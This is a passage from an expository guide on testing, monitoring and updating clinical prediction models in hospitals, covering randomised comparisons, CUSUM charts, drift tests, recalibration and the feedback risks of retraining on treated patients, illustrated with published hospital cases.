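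The savings depend on strong assumptions. Patients, outcome definitions and the treatment that follows a flag must be the same in both trials, and clinicians must follow the two models' recommendations equally. The last assumption is doubtful for alerts, since staff who have learned to ignore one model may respond differently to a more accurate one. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, allow for this by letting a model's effect depend on users' trust in it. They give conditions under which researchers can use data from one earlier trial to estimate an updated model's effect, or at least set limits on it, without enrolling new patients.

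### Fast trials and early stopping

Trials inside a health system can be cheap. Horwitz and colleagues completed ten at NYU Langone in their first year with a team that cost less than $350,000, or under $35,000 per trial, and the count there has since reached 47. They chose questions with many events and quick outcomes that the hospital already recorded. Where the record system couldn't randomise, they used workarounds, such as phoning discharged patients with odd medical-record numbers but not those with even ones. The calls made no difference to readmissions. Staff can predict an odd-or-even rule, so a team that uses one should check that the two groups are similar, as Horwitz and colleagues did.

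The same approach works for the wording, timing or threshold of an alert. It is less suitable for outcomes such as death, which are rare and may come late.

A team can stop a trial early if one option is clearly better or if the trial is unlikely to find a difference, but it has to set the rule for stopping in advance. A team that checks the results five times at equal intervals and stops whenever *P* falls below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of declaring a difference between two identical models. Stricter *P*-value thresholds at each check bring this back to 5%.

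The planned size of a trial can also be wrong. Hot and colleagues give the example of a trial of two swallowing tests, in which pneumonia developed in 18.4% of patients in one group and 12% in the other. The trial had only 126 patients and would have needed 986 to detect such a gap. A check at the halfway point could have led the researchers to recruit more patients or to stop. Updating the estimate of how common the disease is, without looking at results by group, does not increase the risk of a false positive.

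### Consent and oversight

Hospitals routinely improve their own processes without asking patients to join a study, while research normally needs review by an ethics board and often consent. Randomising an improvement project does not by itself make it research. NYU Langone's board classed the rapid trials as quality improvement because the people running them were involved in the care, the risk was minimal, the findings applied mostly to that hospital, the hospital adopted good results promptly, and the trials aimed to increase the use of care that guidelines already recommended. Patients and staff could not opt out. Horwitz and colleagues still registered each trial publicly, and they say that any test of whether a clinical intervention is itself safe or effective should run as a clinical trial.

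A trial comparing two wordings of a vaccination reminder easily meets these criteria, but a trial comparing two sepsis models meets them less clearly, because one model may miss patients the other would have caught, which makes the risk harder to call minimal. The team should ask the ethics board to decide.

The scribe trials had more oversight, though the tools only draft notes. UCLA's ethics board and Health AI Council approved its trial. Physicians had to tell patients about the recording and get verbal consent, according to BiotechHunter's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*. Fewer than 10% of patients declined, and at UW Health only 22 did.

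Withholding a model that is already in use is harder to justify, and, as with hidden alerts, the objection gets stronger as evidence grows that the model works. The objection is weakest when the hospital can't offer the model to everyone anyway. NYU Langone's community health workers were reaching only 7% of eligible patients, so choosing those patients at random didn't deprive anyone.

A trial of two models is easier to defend, since every patient gets one of them. In the example above, the models disagree on 1,800 of the 18,000 patients. A trial would give model A to 900 of these, and 45 of them would deteriorate who would not have with model B. If the hospital had picked model A for everyone, there would have been 90 such cases, and another 90 among the next 18,000 patients. But if the paired records already show that one model catches everything the other does and more, with no extra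 false alerts, it is hard to justify giving anyone the weaker one.

### When a trial is not worth its cost

Some choices between models don't depend on how clinicians respond to the output. For a language model that answers chart questions, like the one in San Diego, the review of conflicting answers described in the previous section is enough, and a trial would add little.

In other cases the effect is too small for a trial of practical size to detect. Suppose a candidate catches four more true cases per 1,000 patients than the current model, and the earlier warning saves one in 20 of those patients. Deaths would fall by 0.2 per 1,000. If 2% of patients die, a trial that randomised everyone would need about 15 million patients. Even if the models disagreed on only 5% of patients and the trial randomised only those, it would have to screen about 700,000. A hospital can't run a trial that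 large, so it has to decide from the paired results and what is already known about the treatment, or run a trial with a more common outcome, such as the time to the first antibiotic.

A trial can also finish too late. The Bern trial was registered in July 2025 and is due to end in November 2027, by which time the hospital may want a newer model. If a vendor updates its product every few months, a two-month trial of how clinicians use it is more practical than a two-year trial of survival.

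Choosing the better model can bring a large gain even when it makes little difference to each visit. The two scribes differed by 7.8%, or about 20 seconds per note. For 1,000 physicians with about 150 visits a month each, the average at UCLA, that would add up to about 10,000 hours a year. The true difference could be close to zero, but if a trial had even a one-in-ten chance of preventing a choice that would lose 10,000 hours a year, it would save an expected 1,000 hours of physicians' time a year.

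## Is a fall in logged performance real?

Suppose a sepsis model had a PPV of 20% when it went live, and its dashboard now shows 14%. The model may have become less accurate, but chance, a renamed laboratory test, outcomes recorded late, healthier patients or successful treatment can each produce the same drop. Refitting the model would be the wrong response to any of these other causes. Chance is the easiest to test, because the team needs only the number of alerts.

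### How far a monthly figure moves by chance

If the true PPV is 20% and the model raises 100 alerts a month, the standard error of the observed monthly PPV is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. About 95% of months will fall within 8 points of the true value, between 12% and 28%, so a single month at 14% is weak evidence of a fall. The range is wider if some patients triggered several alerts. Halving the range takes four times as many alerts.

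If a team tests a model every month at the 5% significance level and the tests are independent, it has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when performance hasn't changed. A hospital that tested ten such models this way would average six false alarms a year.

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which an earlier section introduced, adds up shortfalls over time instead of judging each month separately. The total after month *t* is

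*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (baseline − PPVₜ) − allowance),

starting from zero. The allowance is a monthly shortfall that the team chooses to ignore. Keeping the total at or above zero means that a run of good months can't hide a later fall. The team investigates when the total reaches an alarm line that it set beforehand.

With a baseline PPV of 20%, an allowance of 2 points and an alarm line of 16 points, a model whose PPV is exactly 14% every month raises the running total by 20 − 14 − 2 = 4 points a month, so the total reaches the line in month four. In practice, PPV varies from month to month, as in this invented example.

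| Month | Model that fell to 14%: logged PPV | Total | Unchanged model: logged PPV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 3 | 12% | 6 |
| 2 | 17% | 4 | 22% | 2 |
| 3 | 11% | 11 | 19% | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | 16 | 21% | 0 |

The unchanged model's first month would have failed a monthly significance test, but on the chart its effect fades by month four.

The allowance here is half a standard error and the alarm line is four standard errors. By a standard approximation, a chart with these settings raises a false alarm about once in 28 years and takes about five months on average to detect a fall in PPV to 14%. A monthly test with as few false alarms would take ten months or more to detect the same fall. The chart is slow to detect small falls. If PPV falls only to 17%, the total grows by about one percentage point a month and takes more than a year to reach the alarm line.

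False alarms still add up across many charts. A hospital that tracks three measures in five patient groups for 20 models has 300 charts, and should expect about one false alarm a month. After an alarm, the last month in which that chart's total was zero is a good estimate of when the fall began. The team can compare that date with its list of software updates and new test kits.

### The sex gap in Bern

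Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to track the gap in AUROC between men and women for BEACON, the intensive care model in Bern. They measured the gap in consecutive 18-day periods and used the first two to estimate its baseline and standard deviation. As in the example above, the allowance was half a standard deviation and the warning line was four standard deviations, or 0.225. In early February 2026 the gap for circulatory failure peaked at 0.311 and the CUSUM total reached 0.231, just over the line. It then fell back, and Noori and colleagues think small patient groups probably caused the spike.

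The gap in AUROC between women and men could be noise. The log covers 64 women over 114 days, or about ten new female patients per period. If women deteriorated as often as the whole group, each period's AUROC for women came from about five who went into circulatory failure and five who did not, so one unusual patient could change it substantially. The gap was also the larger AUROC minus the smaller, so noise alone would produce a positive gap even if the model performed equally well for both sexes. The warning line was unreliable too, because it relied on a standard deviation estimated from two values. The 95% confidence interval for such an estimate runs from under half the estimate to about 32 times it.

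The alarm justified checking again in a few months, but not changing the model. Over the whole pilot, the AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men, a more persistent difference that deserves more attention. A CUSUM chart measures change from a baseline, so it can't flag a gap that was there from the start.

Hospitals can't just copy another site's warning line. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested CUSUM charts of gaps between patient groups on simulated data for 16 diseases. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on the set of simulated patients than on the disease, so a line that suited one set did not suit another. To set the line, a team needs a long stable period of its own records, certainly longer than two 18-day periods.

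### Looking for the cause

If a fall is too large or lasts too long to be due to chance, the team can work down this table. The first checks are the quickest, and the later ones depend on them. For example, the team can't reliably compare this year's patients with last year's if the input data are faulty.

| Explanation | Logged field that reveals it | How it could turn a PPV of 20% into 14% |
|---|---|---|
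| Data feed or mapping fault | Inputs, with the time of each value, and the model version | A laboratory renames a test, and the model treats the result as missing |
| Missing or late outcomes | Outcomes, with the date each one arrived | The database query has not yet found 30% of the true cases, and the dashboard counts them as false alerts |
| Changed patients | Target and inputs, such as age, ward and diagnoses | The event rate drops from 3% to 2%, with the same sensitivity and specificity |
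| Treatment effects | Clinical actions, which MedLog stores under outcomes | Treatment after alerts prevents three in ten of the events |
| True change in accuracy | Outputs compared with outcomes, among similar patients | None of the above explains the fall |

**Data faults** come first partly because they are common. Since 2018 Mayo Clinic has used a model called Control Tower to estimate which inpatients need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes the web platform that the clinic's data scientists built to monitor it. The platform compares the past two weeks with the training data. It shows the spread of the risk scores, the values of all 126 inputs, how often each input is missing, and the number of predictions per day, which averages 80,000. A day with no predictions probably means a broken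 data pipeline. The platform also shows how important each input is to the model, so staff can ignore drift in an input that hardly affects the score.

Four people take monthly turns to check the platform every Monday and Thursday, which takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong. The person who built the model is not on the rota, because their main job in monitoring is to retrain it. The team also colour-codes its messages to the palliative care staff. Yellow means the scores may be out of date and staff should use them with caution. Red means a serious fault, such as an input that is missing altogether, and staff should not use the tool until the fault is fixed.

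Faust lists a sample of 14 errors between 2019 and 2023. Most were infrastructure problems, such as slow nightly database updates, a new server certificate and a reboot that nobody had told the team about. The clearest case of drift was a gradual decrease in recorded tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for the test that was not in the training data. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input.

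None of the 14 errors was a true loss of accuracy, but the platform could not have detected one because the team monitored risk scores rather than outcomes. The team had meant to collect outcomes, but this needed a separate data pipeline and other work took priority.

**Late outcomes** affect the most recent months, so a fall that shrinks when the team recalculates it a few weeks later was probably not real. The simplest precaution is to leave a month off the chart until its outcomes have had time to arrive.

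Missing outcomes are harder to handle, because they are seldom missing at random. In the tetanus pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, study clinicians were available to annotate alerts only between 06:00 and 16:00. At night, 39.8% of the model's alerts had a predicted probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% by day. A PPV based on the annotated alerts would therefore leave out many of the alerts with the highest predicted probabilities.

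**A change in patients** can alter the number of alerts before any outcomes are known. *Emerging algorithmic bias* cites a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, as patients' characteristics and symptoms changed. The hospital temporarily disabled the model. To find out how much of a fall in performance comes from the change in patients, a team can recalculate each month's figure for one fixed mix of patients, as described earlier.

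**Treatment effects** are a likely explanation if the records show that clinicians respond to alerts more often, or sooner, than they used to. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that the team must define in causal terms what it is monitoring. For PPV, that means choosing between the logged figure and the corrected one described earlier. The two can move in opposite directions. The chart by Feng and colleagues that tracks only untreated patients is useful here because its false-alarm rate holds even if the model is updated or clinicians change how they use it.

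If none of these explains the fall, the model has probably become less accurate. A team can confirm this by comparing predicted and observed event rates for similar patients before and after the date of the change estimated from the CUSUM chart.

### Four findings about a no-show model

Mount Sinai's records of missed appointments show some problems that call for action and others that look worse than they are. Epic trained the model that predicts missed appointments on more than seven million appointments from 2014 to 2017 at two health systems. Schedulers at Mount Sinai use its score to decide whom to call and when to overbook. From May to December 2025, the model's AUROC there was 0.646. This is well below the 0.77 Epic reported, but Epic's figure came from other patients, so the difference is not evidence that the model got worse.

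Noori and colleagues found four departures from the model's usual performance.

| Finding | Size |
|---|---|
| Severe weather | AUROC lower by up to 0.084; missed visits up by 5.5 points on average, from 18.8% |
| Morning, afternoon and night visits | Predicted rate 5.4 to 13.0 points too high |
| Evening visits (17:00 to 21:59) | Predicted 31.7%, observed 58.5% |
| Appointments changed after booking | Predicted rate 9.6 points too high, against 3.2 for unchanged ones |

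Only the first is a fall over time, and it doesn't call for a change to the model. The weather passes, and refitting the model on the same 22 inputs would not help it account for storms, because those inputs describe the appointment and the patient's history. In a month with three stormy days out of 22 clinic days, the monthly AUROC would drop by only about 0.01. A clinic manager would do better to expect about five more missed visits per 100 on a day of severe weather.

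The 0.084 is probably also an overestimate, since it is the largest fall among several kinds of weather. Noori and colleagues calculated margins of error by resampling patients, but everyone with an appointment on the same day is affected by the same storm. The number of storms therefore limits the strength of the evidence, and a log that ends in December can't contain many winter storms. The recorded outcomes are also worth checking, because a clinic that closes early might record its cancelled visits as missed.

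The evening result looks the worst, and chance can't explain it, because the margin of error with 2,122 records is only about two points. The team should check the outcome label next, since a no-show rate three times the usual one could mean that evening clinics record arrivals differently. It should then check the mix of patients. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments but 5.9% of those at other times, so the model may be wrong about that service at any hour. Evening clinics should stop using the score to overbook until the team knows the cause. Across the hospital, the model failed to predict about 570 missed visits in eight months.

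The over-prediction at other times of day is less striking but affects 2.9 million records. Those predictions added up to at least 157,000 more missed visits than occurred. A clinic that overbooks a session of 20 appointments using a rate 10 percentage points too high will have two patients too many.

The model over-predicted by about 10 points whether or not staff had phoned the patient, so treatment effects don't explain the error, even though phone calls may persuade some patients to attend. The error warrants action, at least in clinics that use the predicted rate itself. Clinics that use the score only to decide whom to call first would gain little from rescaling it.

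In those clinics, when staff changed an appointment after booking, the predicted risk rose by 10.2 points but the observed rate rose by only 3.8. Patients with changed appointments therefore end up too high on the call list, and rescaling every score in the same way would not move them down.

### Do tests for input drift help?

A missed appointment is known the same day, but Clalit's admission model has to wait a year for its outcomes. Teams in that position often test for input drift, which means comparing the model's recent inputs with an older reference set. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It divides an input's range into bins and compares the share of old values in each bin, *p*, with the share of new values, *q*:

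PSI = sum over bins of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* / *p*).

Many teams raise an alarm when it passes 0.2. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested this rule on a public income dataset by drawing new batches for 30 simulated days from the same data, so there was no drift to find.

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
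| 300 | 0 |

With ten bins and *n* new records, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 9 / *n*. For 50 records the average is 0.18, which is close to the alarm threshold even when nothing has changed. The Bern unit admitted about two patients a day in its pilot, so it would have to pool more than three months of admissions to reach 200 records.

Another method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the full distributions of old and new values. It gave false alarms on less than one day in 30 and, when the drift was large, caught it on up to 90% of days. A Bonferroni correction makes each test stricter when many are run. The published counts of false alarms are the same with and without it, so they don't support Singh's conclusion that it reduces false alarms but makes the tests miss some drift.

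Input drift is often harmless. For example, a new LDH test kit at Clalit correctly set off a drift alarm but barely changed the predicted risks. At Mayo Clinic, Control Tower's risk scores had a statistically significant trend over two years, but it was too small to matter. With 80,000 predictions a day, almost any trend is statistically significant. A model can also become wrong while its inputs look the same as before, such as when a new treatment makes an old risk factor less dangerous.

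A good way to handle a drift alarm is to rerun the model with and without the shifted input, as Clalit did. For a model that triggers alerts, the equivalent check is to count how many patients cross the alert threshold.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their answer to the problem of harmless drift is to run two separate tests. The first asks whether the data have changed. The second asks whether performance has dropped by more than a margin *τ* that the team considers clinically meaningful:

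no meaningful fall: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ*; meaningful fall: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*,

where *M*₀ is the performance before deployment and *M*₁ is the performance now.

The margin can change the conclusion. Suppose the PPV was 20% before, and 56 of the latest 400 alerts were correct, which is 14%. The standard error is less than 2 points, so the PPV has clearly fallen. But if the team had set a margin of 5 points, the observed fall of 6 points would not be enough to show that the true fall exceeds the margin (*P* is about 0.29). Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed minimum, which the model would also pass if the minimum were the 10% in the example go-live rule.

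The second test needs outcome labels, which are expensive if clinicians have to read charts to get them. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find missed cases. In the first section's example of 1,000 patients, 13 of the 860 patients without an alert had sepsis, so a random sample of 100 of those 860 charts would include only one or two cases. Dolin and colleagues suggest having clinicians read the charts on which the model is least certain, or using stand-ins such as billing codes, though these can drift too. A team that reads mostly uncertain charts has to reweight the results to represent all patients, because the model makes more errors on those charts.

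A random sample is still the safest choice if nobody would otherwise check the model's work. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers tools that report normal X-rays without a radiologist. The hospital then has no other reading to compare with the tool's, so the paper suggests that radiologists report a random selection of those images.

The case for formal tests is strong for a model that makes one prediction per patient, but weaker for a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes, because the tests assume that the records within each period are independent. Dolin and colleagues also do not cover language models or the causes of a fall in performance. A team that checks performance only after an input alarm will miss falls that happen while the inputs stay the same, so it should label a small sample of outcomes on a regular schedule.

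### How common is real decline?

The most quoted figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, which tested four types of model on 32 datasets and found that 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs got worse with age. The datasets came from several fields, and Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, warn that 91% is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade. They describe decline as a risk, not a certainty, and recommend retraining only after investigating the cause.

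Clinical studies are more informative. The first three in the next table come from *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, and the others come from hospitals discussed earlier.

| Models | Length of follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths, Maryland (four models) | 2.5 years | Could remain effective for over a year, with a gradual decline |
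| Cardiac surgery risk, UK (five models) | Data from 2012 to 2019 | Strong evidence of decline |
| Acute kidney injury (seven models) | 9 years | Ranking stable, calibration worse |
| *C. difficile* infection, Michigan | 1 year | Ranking stable |
| Epic's sepsis model, version 2, Boston | 5.5 months | No drift in weekly AUROC |
| Control Tower, Mayo Clinic | 2 years | Risk scores nearly stable; accuracy not measured |
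| Language model for SEP-1 reports, San Diego | 3 months | No sign of data shift |

The studies that found a decline followed models for years, and most of those that found none lasted a year or less, so the results are compatible with a decline too slow to detect in a few months of records. Tracking only AUROC can also hide a decline, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients and not whether its predicted risks are accurate. The kidney injury models kept ranking patients correctly for nine years while their predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates. The short studies in Boston and Michigan relied mainly on AUROC.

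On this evidence, a sudden fall in logged performance within a few months of go-live is more likely to be a data fault than a true loss of accuracy, unless something as large as the pandemic has happened. Over several years, some loss of calibration is likely. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of AI for antimicrobial resistance, found only one study that had measured drift prospectively, and that study did find drift. One study is too few to show how often models drift, but the review is right that a model shouldn't be assumed stable when nobody has monitored it.

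A language model can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't changed, so a team checking for decline has to ask each question at least twice on the first day as well as months later. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 took a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those differences could be ordinary inconsistency of the kind measured in San Diego.

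## Should a failing model be adjusted, retrained or replaced?

Once a team knows why a model's performance fell, it should make the smallest change that addresses the cause. Larger changes need more data, take longer to test and can introduce new faults. *Learning from drops*, a review of AI for blood-based cancer tests, similarly advises basing the size of the update on the type and size of the decline and on how much new data the team has. The table lists the changes from least to most invasive.

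| Change | What it alters | Cause it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the data feed | The inputs that reach the model | A renamed test or a new file format | Mayo Clinic linked a new troponin code to the old input |
| Change the threshold or alert rule | Which scores trigger an alert | Too many alerts, or alerts at useless times | Bern withheld alerts in the first hour after admission |
| Shift the intercept | Every predicted risk, in the same direction | The event has become rarer or more common | Deaths after lung transplants fell |
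| Rescale (intercept and slope) | Also how spread out the risks are | High risks are too high and low risks too low | An overfitted model |
| Refit | The weight of each input | An input now predicts the event more or less strongly | New York's model gives too much weight to changed appointments |
| Retrain with new inputs | The list of inputs | The model lacks an important predictor | The British heart-risk score QRISK2 became QRISK3 |
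| Replace | The whole model | Another model does better on the same patients | Four health systems moved to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model |

### Changes that leave the model alone

Teams should repair the data first, because refitting a model on faulty inputs builds the fault into it. For the kidney ultrasound model described earlier, restoring the old image format recovered most of the lost accuracy before any retraining.

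In Bern, changing the alert rule was enough. As the first section described, the hospital withheld alarms during the first hour after admission and left the model as it was. Noori and colleagues had found that the alarm rate in that hour was 16.4% per patient-hour among patients who later went into circulatory or respiratory failure and 17.4% among those who stayed stable, so an early alarm did not help doctors tell which patients would deteriorate.

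A rule that withholds alarms for a set time after admission needs no new training data, and a hospital can reverse it in minutes. The hospital can also test the rule on old records before using it. For example, a team could replay its log with delays of 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, and count how many alarms each delay removes and how many deteriorating patients lose their only warning. Withholding early alarms is reasonable in an intensive care unit, where a doctor is usually at the bedside after admission, but riskier on a ward where a new patient may wait hours to see one.

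Sometimes a model is being used on the wrong patients. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure rose to 136 because the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it was still 22. Retraining would not have made the event more common in the new group. The hospital had to choose between spending staff time on screening 136 patients per case and limiting the model to the original group.

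### Recalibration

If a model ranks patients well but its risks are too high or too low, a team can correct the risks with one formula:

logit(new risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(old risk), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The intercept *a* moves all the risks up or down, and the slope *b* changes how spread out they are. The team estimates both by fitting a logistic regression that predicts recent outcomes from the logits of the old risks. To update only the intercept, it fixes *b* at 1.

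Suppose the event has become rarer and the fitted values are *a* = −0.75 and *b* = 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has a logit of −0.85. Subtracting 0.75 gives −1.60, which converts back to a risk of about 17%. If the model is overconfident, the slope *b* is below 1. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%.

Neither correction changes the AUROC as long as *b* is positive, because the AUROC depends only on how the model orders patients by risk, and both corrections preserve that order.

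Recalibration can change who triggers an alert, though. If the hospital in the example keeps its alert threshold at 30%, only patients whose old risk was about 48% or more will now trigger one. If it lowers the threshold to 17%, the same patients trigger alerts as before. For a model that only triggers alerts, shifting the intercept therefore has the same effect as changing the threshold. The shift matters more when doctors read the percentage itself or a clinic uses it to plan.

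A single correction also can't fix errors that run in opposite directions. New York's appointment model predicted too many missed visits during the day and too few in the evening. Lowering its intercept by 0.55 would bring the daytime prediction down from 29% to the actual 19%. But it would also cut the evening prediction from 32% to 21%, when 59% of evening patients missed their visits. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, explains that simple updates work poorly when inputs have different effects in the new patients and the errors are inconsistent across the range of risk. Researchers may then have to re-estimate the weights of individual inputs.

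A team should leave a miscalibrated model alone, at least for a while, if the miscalibration comes from a local way of recording outcomes that will soon change. For example, if a hospital's pathologists grade tumours in an unusual way but plan to adopt the standard method next year, a model recalibrated to their old grades will be miscalibrated once they switch.

The second case is a model used as a benchmark for the quality of care. Vanderbilt uses a score called LACE+ to compare its readmissions with the number expected. Davis, Walsh and Matheny found signs that readmissions were falling below the prediction in the last year of the records they examined. That could mean that the model had drifted or that care had improved. Recalibrating the score to the hospital's own rate would hide any improvement, so Davis and colleagues recommend updating benchmark models at the regional or national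 level.

### How often does recalibration match refitting?

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) made the most detailed comparison, in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They built a model of death within a year of a lung transplant from 2,853 American patients who had the operation between 2007 and 2009. They then went through the next six years quarter by quarter, updating the model on one quarter's patients and testing it on the next quarter's. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The death rate fell from 17.8% in 2007–2009 to 13.2% in the six years that followed.

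One strategy is a *closed testing procedure*, which uses the new records to determine how much to update the model. It first tests whether a full refit fits those records significantly better than the current model. If it doesn't, the team keeps the current model. If it does, the procedure compares the refit with an intercept shift, then with a new intercept and slope, and chooses the simplest version that the refit does not significantly outperform.

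The table shows the results of quarterly updates using patients from either the latest quarter or the latest eight quarters. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal.

| Strategy | Values re-estimated | AUROC, one quarter | Slope, one quarter | AUROC, eight quarters | Slope, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Shift the intercept | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.608 | 0.80 |
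| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.607 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | 7.2 on average | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.600 | 0.64 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting on a single quarter performed worst. It estimated 15 values from about 60 deaths, or four deaths per value, and produced very overconfident predictions. Refitting on eight quarters, with about 480 deaths, came close to recalibration but never beat it. The two recalibration strategies worked about as well with 60 deaths as with 480. Closed testing made 12 updates instead of 24, but five of the 12 were full refits on one quarter's patients, which probably explains its low AUROC.

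The replay gave updating an advantage it would not have in practice. It used each quarter's one-year deaths to update the model for the next quarter, but a hospital would have to wait a year for that data. The model also ranked patients poorly throughout, with an AUROC near 0.60 under every strategy. None of these updates could fix that, so a team in this position should look for better inputs or another model.

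*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* reports a case in which the closed testing procedure selected refitting. The model predicts the outcome of an early pregnancy of unknown location. On more recent patients, the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.172 for the original model, 0.165 after an intercept shift, 0.158 after full recalibration and 0.157 after refitting. Refitting was statistically better than full recalibration, but few clinics would notice a difference of 0.001. Letting the inputs have curved effects and adding the hormone progesterone as a new input lowered the score to 0.150, a larger improvement than refitting made over full recalibration.

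Other studies also favour small updates. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found that an intercept shift was more reliable than a full refit when current outcomes were few and the slope was stable. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a period with a constant event rate and found that continually updated models were slightly worse calibrated than a model left alone, because each update added noise. When the event rate rose or fell, the untouched model's ranking and slope stayed stable and only its intercept drifted.

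An update can also be too small. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for choosing an update that accounts for the number of new records and also works for machine-learning models. With few new records, the test chose simpler updates than may have been ideal. A team that recalibrates for lack of data should therefore reconsider that choice once it has more.

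### When to retrain, and on how much data

Many models are updated on a fixed schedule. QRISK, for example, is updated every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. Katz (2026), writing about models in general, proposes updating in response to evidence instead, partly so that auditors can see why a model changed. The simulation with a constant event rate supports this view, because routine updates did slight harm there. A sensible compromise is to check the model on a schedule but update it only if the check finds a meaningful fall in performance.

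Refitting a model also means balancing how recent the data are against how many patients they cover. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 inpatients that were updated on a sliding window of 2,000 patients, a size chosen with sample-size formulas and a search over possible windows. A smaller window would have followed the pandemic more closely but might have held too few patients to fit the models.

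*When to Retrain after Drift*, by Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, offers a test that estimates how much data a team needs after a sudden change before retraining gives a stable model. The test is not specific to medicine. It assumes that the present state of the system producing the data shapes the next one, so it may suit a stream of vital signs from one patient better than a list of separate admissions.

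### The hazard of retraining on treated patients

Live records reflect what clinicians did about the model's alerts, so a model retrained on them can stop flagging patients who benefit from the alerts. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 patients, extra treatment cut the number of events among the 100 flagged patients from 40 to 20. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk for such patients at only 20%. If the alert threshold is 25%, the new model flags none of them, doctors stop giving the extra treatment, and 40 of every 100 have the event. If the team then retrains on that year's records alone, the estimate returns to 40% and the alerts resume. Both retrained models would pass a calibration check, since each fits the records used to train it.

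Recalibration reduces this problem but does not remove it. An intercept shift of about −0.56 would match the model's average prediction to the lower event rate in the treated records. It would cut the predicted risk of the 100 flagged patients from 40% to 28%, and that of the other 900 from 2% to 1.2%, although nothing about those 900 had changed.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the effect of using predictive models in 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked, and held sensitivity at 90%.

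| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain a mortality model once, after its use | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Build a mortality model after a kidney injury model is already in use | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Use both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

A model that loses 10 percentage points of specificity flags 100 more of every 1,000 patients who don't have the event. The second scenario matters to hospitals that have never retrained a model, because a new model can be affected by an older one. The ranges are wide because a hospital rarely knows in advance how its clinicians will respond. The simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from tabular data.

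A prediction can also come true because doctors act on it. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctors trust it and give palliative care instead of treatment, so the patient dies. When the model is retrained, that death counts as a correct prediction, and the new version flags more patients like that one.

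One study simulated how a model's false alarms can corrupt the labels used to update it, using 31,269 intensive care stays from a Boston hospital, in which about 10% of patients died. Each false alarm became a recorded death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. The researchers reset the threshold after every update to keep the false positive rate at 20%, but they could measure that rate only on the corrupted labels. When doctors trusted the model completely, the false positive rate on clean data rose with each update while the AUROC stayed stable, so a team monitoring only the AUROC would have missed the problem. When the researchers replayed the records year by year, a model updated yearly outperformed an unchanged one if there was no feedback from false alarms, but did worse if there was.

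Retraining could make a sepsis model underestimate or overestimate risk, because alerts can both prevent sepsis and create sepsis labels, as described earlier. Prevented cases lower the risk that the next version predicts for similar patients, while created labels raise it, like the false deaths in Adam and colleagues' study. Which effect is larger will depend on how the hospital's clinicians respond to alerts.

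Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, but several remedies reduce the damage:

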